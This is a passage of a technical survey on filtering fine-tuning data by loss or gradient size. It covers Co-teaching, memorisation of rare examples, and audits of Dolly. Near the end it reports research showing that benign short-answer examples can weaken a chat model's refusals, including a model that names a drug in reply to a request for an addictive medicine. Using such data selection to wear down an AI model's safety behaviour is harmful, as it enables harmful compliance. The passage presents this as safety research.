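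Meng and colleagues tested the method on 91,223 YouTube videos in 239 categories, many of them wrongly labelled. They labelled a video with a category if the category's name appeared in its title or description, and stopped raising $\lambda$ after about 100 rounds. Standard self-paced learning, which chooses examples by loss alone, had a mean average precision (a score for how well the model ranks all the videos in each category) of 0.414, compared with 0.469 for training on everything. It did better only among the top five videos, where 79.3% were right, compared with 78.2% for training on everything. Adding outside information about which groups of videos probably had correct labels raised its mean average precision to 0.533.

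Gentler versions replace the on-off rule with a weight that falls gradually as the loss rises. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (Ma, Liu and Meng, 2017) gives $e^{-\ell/\lambda}$ as an example. Sanyal and colleagues later used the same formula against forgetting, although they computed the weights only once. Integrating the weight gives the loss that the method in effect minimises, $\lambda(1-e^{-\ell/\lambda})$, which flattens out without ever becoming constant. With $\lambda=2$, the example with a loss of 3.0 keeps 22% of its gradient and the one with a loss of 6.0 keeps 5%. Ma and colleagues prove that training with such weights approaches points where the total flattened loss has zero slope. Their proof requires the weight to change continuously with the loss, so it doesn't cover the on-off rule.

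### The order in which networks learn

Permanently dropping high-loss examples makes sense if their labels are usually wrong. The main reason to expect this comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). Researchers already knew that a large network can memorise completely random labels. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn real data differently, picking up common patterns first.

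In one experiment, researchers trained a small network for a single pass from 100 different random starting points. With real images, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples were all about equally difficult. In another experiment, they gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it memorised the wrong ones.

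This order follows from how training works. A correctly labelled photograph of a horse resembles thousands of others with the same label, and a training step on any of them tends to lower its loss too. Training on those photographs raises the loss of a horse labelled "ship", which stays high until the network has trained on that particular image often enough to memorise it. Early in training, a high loss is therefore a good sign of a wrong label, but some correctly labelled images have a high loss too. The real images that the network got wrong nearly every time had correct labels, and training on other images does little to lower the loss of a correctly labelled image unlike any of them.

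### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) turned this into a training method in *Co-teaching*. It uses two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image.
2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one selected.

The exchange guards against a network reinforcing its own mistakes. If one network has started to memorise a wrong label, its loss on that image is low, so it will keep selecting the image. The other network started from different weights and may not have made the same mistake.

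The share of each batch that the networks keep in pass $T$ over the data is

$$R(T)=1-\tau\,\min\!\left(\frac{T}{10},\,1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume is known. If half the labels are wrong, the networks keep 95% of each batch in the first pass, 75% in the fifth and 50% from the tenth onward. Self-paced learning runs in the opposite direction, from few examples to all of them. Both start from the observation that easy examples come first, but Co-teaching treats the remaining high-loss examples as errors, while self-paced learning treats them as lessons for later. A filter that permanently removes high-loss examples needs Co-teaching's assumption.

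Han and colleagues tested the method on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They deliberately corrupted labels, either by choosing a random wrong class or by always choosing the next class in the list, which they call pair flipping. The accuracies are averages over the last ten of 200 training passes.

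| Data and wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 50% random | 66.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 76.3% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 48.9% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0% | 34.8% |

These are large gains, but with 20% random label errors, a method that discards nothing did better, reaching 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class and adjusts the predictions to match. With pair flipping, its estimates failed and its accuracy fell to 6.6%.

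The choice of $\tau$ also mattered a great deal. On MNIST with 45% pair flipping, discarding 45% of each batch gave an accuracy of 87.6%. Discarding 56% raised it to 97.9%, because some wrong labels had remained among the images selected at 45%. Discarding 67.5%, only about 11 points more, lowered it to 69.5%, even though MNIST has thousands of similar digits and some correctly labeled ones can be discarded without much harm.

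Ordinary training looks especially bad in the table because 200 passes give a network plenty of time to memorise wrong labels. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, also reported each method's accuracy at its best pass, which they chose using held-out images.

| Data and corrupted labels | Ordinary, last pass | Ordinary, best pass | Co-teaching, best pass |
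| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 55.2% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair | 56.1% | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 42.0% | 53.0% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair | 44.4% | 45.7% | 50.4% |

On CIFAR-10, stopping training at the right moment worked as well as Co-teaching or better. On CIFAR-100, Co-teaching still scored 5 to 11 points higher. Part of its advantage therefore comes from preventing the harm of training for too long. Developers often fine-tune language models for only one to three passes over the data, so there is probably less memorisation to prevent.

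Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, support the link between high loss and wrong labels but not the conclusion that the lowest losses are best. They gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images random labels and kept only a quarter of the images. A random quarter gave an accuracy of 81.8%. The quarter with the highest scores on the measure of Paul and colleagues, the length of the error vector, gave 27.5%, because keeping the most surprising examples tends to keep the mislabelled ones.

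However, Horváth and colleagues also report that selecting the images with the smallest losses gives the cleanest training set but the least informative one, because it contains only easy images. In one of their own methods, they briefly train three networks, rank all the images by loss in each, and keep those whose average rank is closest to the middle. This method beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 points in every test with wrong labels. The result is probably the best support in the research on noisy labels for Bach and colleagues' similar preference for moderate gradients.

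### When correct examples have the smaller loss

Gui and colleagues worked out conditions under which small-loss selection is sure to pick correct labels. They describe the errors with a table $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each example has exactly one true class.
- The chance of an error depends only on that class, and not on anything else about the example.
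- For every class $i$, $T_{ii}$ is larger than every other entry in its row and its column.

The last condition means that members of a class get the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, and more often than members of any other class get that label.

The proof uses the fact that a network that minimises the expected loss on the noisy data learns the labels' actual frequencies. For an example of true class $i$, it therefore gives label $j$ a probability of $T_{ij}$, so the loss is $-\log T_{ij}$ if the observed label is $j$. If the label is correct, the loss is $-\log T_{jj}$. Since $T_{jj}$ is the largest entry in column $j$, every correctly labelled example with label $j$ has a smaller loss than every mislabelled example with that label.

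The argument compares only examples with the same observed label. Suppose a company's support tickets are about accounts, refunds or billing, and staff often mislabel them. Each cell below gives the probability of a label, followed by the resulting loss.

| True subject | Labelled "account" | Labelled "refund" | Labelled "billing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | 0.40 (loss 0.92) | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.30 (1.20) |
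| Refund | 0.03 (3.51) | 0.52 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.80) |
| Billing | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.90 (0.11) |

All the conditions hold, and the correct tickets have the smallest loss within each column, but not always across columns. A refund ticket wrongly labelled "billing" has a loss of 0.80, less than the 0.92 of a correctly labelled account ticket. A filter with a single threshold of 0.85 would keep the mislabelled refund tickets and remove every account ticket, including the correctly labelled ones.

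No real network reproduces the frequencies perfectly, but a second theorem allows its probabilities to be off by less than half the difference between the two table entries being compared. To separate correct billing tickets from misfiled refunds, the error has to stay below $(0.90-0.45)/2=0.225$. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that after ordinary training on limited data, the error may stay within the limit for only some of the examples.

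They therefore changed small-loss selection in two ways. They averaged each example's loss over all passes, because the loss fluctuates from pass to pass, and they selected examples separately within each observed label. To imitate realistic mistakes on CIFAR-10, they mislabelled 40% of the examples in certain classes, for instance labelling trucks as cars or cats as dogs. Of the examples Co-teaching then selected, 90.6% had correct labels. Averaging raised this to 92.0%, and selecting class by class raised it to 95.0%. When the errors were spread evenly over all classes, selecting class by class made almost no difference, as expected from the theorem. When they violated the condition the table must meet, by relabelling 50% or 60% of each class as the next class, some mislabelled examples had smaller losses than correctly labelled ones.

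*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also found that averaging helps. No method was best in every setting, but the most reliable one averaged the network's probabilities over all training passes and compared the given label's average with the highest average among the other labels. Co-teaching and filters that score each batch once use only the most recent loss.

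Gui and colleagues also tried keeping the rejected images in training without their labels and letting the network supply its own. With half the labels on CIFAR-10 corrupted at random, this raised accuracy from 88.2% with the selected images alone to 93.4%. The gain of 5.2 points exceeded the 3.4 points that selection had added over the best pass of ordinary training. Images can still be useful for training when their labels are wrong, and Li and Zhu cite the loss of useful examples as one reason later research kept suspect images without labels instead of discarding them. A filter that removes whole examples from fine-tuning data likewise discards the prompts along with the answers.

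### Assumptions that fine-tuning text may not meet

Small-loss selection works best when errors are random and unrelated to one another, but errors in text often follow a pattern. If a pharmacy copied all its doses for one drug from an outdated leaflet, the wrong answers would be consistent with one another, and a model could learn them as quickly as correct ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that Co-teaching and its successor DivideMix both depend on wrong examples being harder to fit.

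The networks in the experiments of Arpit and colleagues and Han and colleagues started from random weights, so an example's loss reflected how well it matched the other training examples. Fine-tuning starts from a language model that has already been trained, so at first the loss mostly reflects how well an example matches that earlier training. A popular misconception may have a low loss because it appeared many times in the earlier data, while its correction may have a high loss.

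Correct labels also have to outnumber each kind of error. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching on medical images with label errors that depended on the image. When 50% of the labels were wrong, most correctly labeled examples had lower losses than the mislabeled ones. At 90%, the network quickly fitted the wrong labels, and their losses became small as well. For text, the balance matters separately for each kind of question, because a file can be 99% correct and still contain the wrong answer every time it mentions a particular drug.

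Research on safety drift more often uses data with hardly any errors. Co-teaching requires knowing the share of wrong labels, and *XMix* (2026) lists this as a continuing weakness of selection methods, along with their tendency to choose too many examples from easy classes. A rule that discards the highest-loss fifth of an error-free file discards only correct answers. Bach and colleagues want to remove terse answers, which are also mostly correct, because of their effect on refusals. No experiment on wrong labels measures that effect.

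Comparing losses is even harder for text, because answers don't fall into a small set of labels. A developer could imitate class-by-class selection by comparing one-word answers only with other one-word answers, or medical questions only with other medical questions. But the theorem of Gui and colleagues still wouldn't apply, because it assumes that every example has exactly one right answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a common antibiotic and ten one-word answers are equally good. A perfect model gives each a probability of 0.1, so whichever one appears in the data has a loss of 2.3. If the same model gives a probability of 0.2 to a wrong "yes" to a yes-or-no question, that answer has a loss of only 1.6.

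## The case that these filters discard rare and informative examples

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled photographs of skin conditions. Of these, 9,500 show correctly labelled common conditions, 300 show correctly labelled rare conditions, and 200 have wrong labels. The hospital trains a model briefly, drops the 500 photographs with the highest loss, and trains again on the rest.

| Photographs | Before | Dropped | After |
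| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, correct label | 9,500 (95%) | 110 | 9,390 (98.8%) |
| Rare, correct label | 300 (3%) | 210 | 90 (0.9%) |
| Wrong label | 200 (2%) | 180 | 20 (0.2%) |

Only 36% of the discarded photographs had wrong labels, while 42% were correctly labeled photographs of rare conditions. Anyone who audits the labels will still conclude that the filter worked, because the share of wrong labels falls from 2% to 0.2%. The damage may not show up in average accuracy either. If 3% of patients have a rare condition and accuracy on them falls from 70% to 40%, average accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, and cleaner labels for the common conditions could easily make up for that.

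This example is invented, but researchers have found the same pattern in real image collections. They also have a theory of why models need rare examples.

### The long-tail argument

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tries to explain why the most accurate classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of case. Photographs of birds, for instance, vary in species, distance and background. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.

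In a long-tailed dataset, many kinds appear exactly once. If the other examples don't reveal the label of such an example, the model can only get that kind right by memorising it. Feldman defines the memorisation of example $i$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i].$$

A model does badly on rare and informative examples until it has trained on them, so they start with a high loss. A filter that drops them at that point prevents the model from learning them.

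The value of memorising an example depends on how common its kind is among future cases. In a dataset of $n$ examples, a kind that makes up about $1/n$ of all cases will appear about once, and memorising that example lowers the overall error by about $1/n$. A far rarer kind may also appear once, by chance, and memorising it gains almost nothing. A single example doesn't show which kind it is, so a model has to memorise the others too if it is to benefit from the useful ones.

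Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. On average over possible datasets,

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{number of single examples the model gets wrong}),$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbf E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbf E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind. The chance that a kind appears exactly once among $n$ examples is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the kinds that do.

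Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, with the $i$-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15%. Multiplying 17% by 0.47 gives about 8 points, and correct guesses among the ten classes reduce this to about 7.

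The theorem extends to data with some wrong labels, provided the observed label is still the most likely one. The extra error from not fitting a single example is then smaller, and is proportional to the gap in probability between that label and the next most likely one. But this doesn't justify keeping every high-loss example. If one photograph of a common mole has the wrong label, thousands of others have the right one, and memorising the error can only do harm. Under Feldman's theory, the hospital should drop errors among the common conditions and keep nearly everything rare, which it can't do by loss alone.

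The theory also assumes that a model knows nothing useful about a kind of example before it sees one. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets, and warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. Rare cases that a language model learned in pre-training should pass a loss filter, so in fine-tuning the argument applies mainly to cases that are new to the model.

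### What removing memorised images costs

Measuring memorisation exactly would mean retraining a model many times without each example, which for 50,000 images takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. They estimated memorisation by comparing the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't, and used the same comparison to measure how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image.

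Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 test images, or 8.9% of the test set, and 774 of these each depended on a single training image. They then removed all the training images in the pairs and trained again. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy came from those 888 images, as the theory predicts.

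A loss filter would do less harm than this result suggests, because Feldman and Zhang chose the images for their effect on the test set. The strongest pairs were also almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which CIFAR-100 contains because of how its creators collected it. The other pairs, more than 80% of the total, were weaker, and most showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

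Another of their experiments more closely resembles filtering. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, about 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, because they were rare, odd or mislabelled. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore helped more than average ones, even though some were mislabelled, but the difference is modest. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them, about 6%, noticeably helped with any test image. A larger test set would reveal more useful ones, but most memorised images probably contribute little.

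There is less evidence from language tasks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on them, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, discarding a rare example may hurt performance on those combinations as well as on similar examples.

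### Minority classes in medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* has the clearest case of a small-loss filter deleting rare examples. One of its datasets, DermaMNIST, has about 7,000 training photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, one much larger than the rest. The researchers gave about 20% of the photographs a wrong label that was plausible for the image according to a trained model's predictions. They then applied Co-teaching, which trains two networks on each other's low-loss examples.

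Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labelled photograph of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled photograph of two minority classes, numbered 3 and 6. Those photographs had higher losses than most of the mislabelled photographs in the dataset. The final model scored zero on both classes. DISC, which selects examples by the model's confidence, also discarded every correctly labelled photograph of class 3.

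The next table compares accuracy over the last five passes. The top four datasets have artificial errors at a rate of 20%, and the bottom three have errors that people or software made when labelling real medical images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| OrganCMNIST (abdominal scans) | 88.1% | 90.9% |
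| ImPathMNIST (bowel tissue, unequal classes) | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| DRTiD (retinas) | 46.4% | 38.3% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retinas) | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 37.1% | 35.3% |

Co-teaching doesn't always do worse overall when classes are unequal, since it didn't on the blood cell and abdominal scan datasets, which also have unequal classes. The amount of noise matters too. With 50% wrong labels on DermaMNIST, Co-teaching reached 65.7% and ordinary training 55.4%. Most of that advantage came from not memorising wrong labels late in training, because the two methods scored 70.1% and 69.6% at their best passes through the data.

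The researchers made ImPathMNIST from a dataset with classes of similar size by shrinking some until the largest had 100 times as many images as the smallest. With 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class of the original dataset. On ImPathMNIST, it still did better overall but worse on the minority classes. Since the images came from the same source, the change in class sizes is the likely cause. The overall gain of 5.1 points in the table doesn't show this, just as average accuracy wouldn't in the hospital example.

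Community health workers labeled the retinal images in DRTiD with one of five grades of diabetic eye disease. Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the first three classes and failed completely on the last two. If the classes are numbered in the order the benchmark lists the grades, the model missed the two most severe forms of the disease.

### Shrinking large gradients and enlarging them

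Research on privacy offers related evidence about gradient norms. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect a model. For each example with gradient $g$, it first clips the gradient to a maximum length $S$,

$$g\;\rightarrow\;g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{S}{\|g\|_2}\right),$$

and then adds random noise to the batch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that this hurts small groups most. They cut the number of training images of the handwritten digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient norm was 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the well-represented digits. With $S=1$, clipping shortens both to 1, so the rare digit loses its fourfold advantage per example.

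| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

With both clipping and noise, accuracy on the well-represented digit 2 was still 98%. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit by only 4 points, so most of the harm occurs only when clipping and noise are combined. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rare groups have large gradients than that limiting those gradients does severe harm. But a magnitude filter goes further than clipping because it removes an example's gradient entirely instead of shortening it. Group size is also not the only factor, since reptiles were fairly rare in a collection of nature photographs and the private model still did well on them.

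If high-loss examples often belong to groups that a model neglects, a developer could give them more weight instead of less. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, did this in two stages. They trained a model for a limited number of passes and collected the set $E$ of training examples it still got wrong. Then they trained a new model on everything, multiplying the loss on those examples by a factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$:

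$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i.$$

The test used data in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. A model can therefore do well on average by treating men as not blond. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

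| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Share of the worst group in $E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 96.9% |

The last column matters most for filtering. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training data, and Liu and colleagues gave more weight to a set of examples that included 94.7% of them. A filter that dropped the same set would have deleted nearly all of them. The same pattern holds in the two text datasets, which consist of sentences and comments.

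However, the individual high-loss examples weren't especially informative. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one in Waterbirds with a random example from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. The examples were valuable because they came from neglected groups, so a filter could safely drop some if it kept enough others from those groups.

Upweighting lowered average accuracy on all four datasets, and it needs a small validation set with the groups marked to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on blond men fell to 40.6%, worse than under ordinary training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) adds that the method can fail if the first model overfits, because that model then makes few mistakes, which leaves few examples to upweight. The method would also work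 poorly on data with many wrong labels, since the second model would train hardest on the mislabeled examples.

Liu and colleagues also compared their fixed set with a method that repeatedly picks the examples with the highest current loss. On Waterbirds, that method sometimes selected as little as 20% of the worst group, because the examples with the highest loss kept changing. Similarly, Bach and colleagues' filter might drop a rare example on one pass and keep it on the next, if the developer makes another pass.

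### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

Several methods try to keep the useful high-loss examples and drop only the mislabelled ones.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, let a model occasionally try high-loss examples that it has rarely selected. If an example is correct, its loss should fall quickly once the model trains on it, whereas the loss on a mislabelled example should fall more slowly. They rank examples by a lower estimate of the loss,

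$$\ell^*=\tilde\mu-c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t)}{n_t}},$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is an average of the example's recent losses with outliers removed, $t$ is the number of losses recorded, $n_t$ is how often the model has selected the example, and $c$ sets how strongly to favour neglected examples. Other things being equal, an example selected once gets three times the discount of one selected nine times.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on rare classes by cutting the digits 0 to 4 in MNIST to 1% of their usual number and corrupting between 10% and 40% of the labels. The rare digits then made up roughly 1% of the training data, but only 0.05% to 0.12% of what Co-teaching selected and 0.32% to 0.60% of what the new method selected. With 10% wrong labels, the new method was nearly 30 points more accurate than the alternatives. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it still selected too few rare digits.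 The method also depends on trying examples repeatedly, and the MNIST experiments ran for 200 passes through the data, far more than developers usually make when fine-tuning a language model.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measure how quickly a model forgets an example instead of how slowly it learns it. They split the data in half, train a model on one half until it gets every example right, and then continue training on only the other half. An example's forgetting time is the pass after which the model never gets it right again.

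In a simulation where each example's group was known, a model trained on one half of the data and then on the other quickly forgot mislabelled examples from the first half, slowly forgot rare ones, and never forgot complex ones, which were correctly labelled but hard to learn. The second half contains many correctly labelled examples that resemble a mislabelled one, and each pushes the model back toward the right label. It contains almost nothing that resembles a rare example, so little pushes the model away from what it memorised. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, in which the model also forgets the rare examples if training continues forever.

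The AUC measures how well forgetting time identifies wrong labels. It is the probability that a random mislabelled example is ranked as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 10% of the labels corrupted on CIFAR-10, forgetting time scored 0.938, compared with 0.740 for the time the model took to learn an example. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time scored 0.865, which was lower than the 0.899 from counting the passes on which the model was right during ordinary training. Combining the ranks for learning and forgetting time raised the score to 0.926.

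Experiments that remove training examples give more direct evidence about filters. When Maini and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images that the model learned last, accuracy fell more than when they removed images at random. Removing the images it forgot first raised accuracy when the data contained wrong labels, and otherwise reduced accuracy less than random removal did. Images learned late, like those with high loss, include both errors and valuable rare examples, while images forgotten early are mostly errors.

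Maini and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, an early language model, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences BERT forgot within three passes of the second stage were all mislabelled, such as "Lacks depth" with a positive label. This is encouraging for text, but the evidence is a list of examples from a task with two possible answers, and open-ended responses are much harder to mark as remembered or forgotten. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate, because the model forgets nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is very high.

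Maini and colleagues' results on forgetting time seem to contradict *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, which holds that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. Both can be right, because their method mostly detects errors among common kinds of example, where other examples show the correct label. If the only photograph of a rare condition is mislabelled, the other half of the data is unlikely to reveal the error.

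Mindermann and colleagues proposed a further method in 2022, in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. They train a reference model on separate, held-out data and subtract its loss from that of the model in training:

$$\text{reducible loss}=\ell_{\text{current}}-\ell_{\text{reference}}.$$

Mindermann and colleagues train on the examples where the current model's loss exceeds a reference model's loss by the most. Suppose the current model has a loss of 4.6 on each of two examples. If the first has a wrong label, the reference model will probably do badly on it too, with a loss of perhaps 4.5, leaving a difference of 0.1. If the second is correct and learnable, the reference loss might be 1.2, leaving a difference of 3.4. The method would keep the second example and drop the first. On Clothing-1M, a large set of clothing photographs from the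 web, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than ordinary training and reached an accuracy 2 points higher.

Filters that compare the loss of the model being trained with that of a reference model trained on held-out data can also discard rare examples. A drug interaction that occurs twice in a pharmacy's file may not occur in the held-out data. Both models then have a high loss on it, the difference between their losses is close to zero, and the filter discards it along with typing errors.

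## What the filters remove from language-model training data

The clearest evidence that loss filters delete rare examples comes from images, where researchers know the class of every picture. Text is rarely labeled by class, so researchers have to read the high-scoring examples and describe them to find out what a filter removes. Bach and colleagues did this for Dolly and found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly very short.

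### The Dolly audit

Bach and colleagues scored 10,000 Dolly examples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and divided them into three groups by gradient norm.

| Group average | Lowest gradients | Moderate gradients | Highest gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Loss | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

By the paper's count, classification tasks made up 28.6% of the high-gradient group, about twice their share of Dolly as a whole (about 13%). Closed questions, which ask about a supplied passage, were only slightly more common in the high-gradient group (15.2%) than in Dolly (about 12%). More than half of the high-gradient group belongs to other categories, which the paper doesn't list.

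Bach and colleagues conclude that these examples are format mismatches, like the pharmacy's bare "No". This is plausible for many of them, but a short answer can also be improbable because the model hasn't learned it. One test, which the audit doesn't include, would be to add "answer in one word" to each prompt and compute the loss again. The loss should fall sharply if the problem was only the format.

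### How much length explains

Because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens, short answers would have larger gradients even if their tokens were no harder to predict. If each of the $T$ token gradients has length $s$, and the average cosine between two of them is $\rho$, then

$$\|g\|^2=s^2\left[\frac1T+\left(1-\frac1T\right)\rho\right].$$

If the token gradients are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and the norm is $s/\sqrt T$. In the audit, the answers in the low-gradient group were 17.5 times as long as those in the high-gradient group, so length alone would make the norms differ by a factor of $\sqrt{17.5}=4.2$. The loss per token differed by a factor of 3.1. If a token's gradient grows in proportion to its loss, the two factors multiply to 13, close to the observed ratio of 12.4. The same calculation for the moderate and low groups gives 2.7, and the observed ratio is 2.9.

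This calculation is rough, and the close match is partly luck. The calculation uses group averages instead of individual examples, and it assumes that gradients keep growing with the loss, although gradients at the logits level off. It also assumes that token gradients are unrelated, which matters most because an average cosine of just 0.05 between them would cut the length factor from 4.2 to 1.6.

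Measurements suggest that the gradient norm falls more slowly with length than $1/\sqrt{T}$. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\log T$, which would give a factor of 2.2 for the lengths in the audit. *DeGMatch* (2026) compared the gradients of long reasoning answers with their average direction and found that longer answers tended to have gradients closer to that direction (a rank correlation of 0.65). This would be expected if token gradients share a component that averaging doesn't cancel.

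Longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports a negative correlation between gradient norm and answer length throughout the fine-tuning of a Llama-2 model on Tulu V2, a collection of instructions. *LESS* (2024) reports a strong negative correlation across several datasets. In that paper, a selection method that favoured large gradients picked mostly short examples, and the resulting models did markedly worse than models trained on a selection that ignored gradient size, and sometimes worse than models trained on random examples. A filter that drops examples with large gradients has the opposite bias, towards removing short answers.

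### Correcting for length

Guan and colleagues found the same bias while looking for harmless examples that damage safety. They ranked examples by squared gradient norm, and over 90% of the top 100 had very short answers. To test whether short answers alone do harm, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from each of several length ranges. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although they tested only one category of request. The model also became terse. After training on one-word answers, it responded to a request for an addictive medicine with only the name of a drug.

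Guan and colleagues attribute this to shallow refusal training, which mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A short answer contains only those tokens, so training on it changes the part of the response that refusal depends on. If they are right, some of the protection that Bach and colleagues achieved may come from dropping short answers, which a developer could do by counting tokens, without computing gradients. None of the methods Bach and colleagues compared selects examples by length, so their experiments can't show how much gradients add beyond a length filter.

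Guan and colleagues corrected their ranking with the score

$$\log\left(\|g\|^2+1\right)+\log(T+1).$$

The formula uses logarithms to bring the two quantities onto a similar scale, since the squared norms ran from about 100 to 1,000,000 and the lengths only up to about 1,000. It also happens to be close to the correction implied by the square-root rule. Without the added 1s, it equals $\log(\|g\|^2T)$, and if $\|g\|^2=s^2/T$, the length cancels. Applying this correction to the averages from the Dolly audit shrinks the gap in norm between the high and low groups from a factor of 12.4 to 3.0. The remaining gap is about as large as the difference in loss.

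The 100 high-influence examples that did about as much damage as openly harmful data came from this corrected ranking. They weakened refusals more than the examples from the uncorrected ranking and left the model far more useful. On MT-bench, which scores general helpfulness out of 10, models trained on the corrected selections from Dolly and Alpaca scored 3.48 and 3.85, compared with 1.58 and 1.60 for the uncorrected ones. So shortness isn't the only thing that makes an example with harmless content dangerous. A filter that uses the raw norm can discard an innocent one-word answer and keep a long one whose gradient is unusually large for its length.

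### Accuracy on the new task

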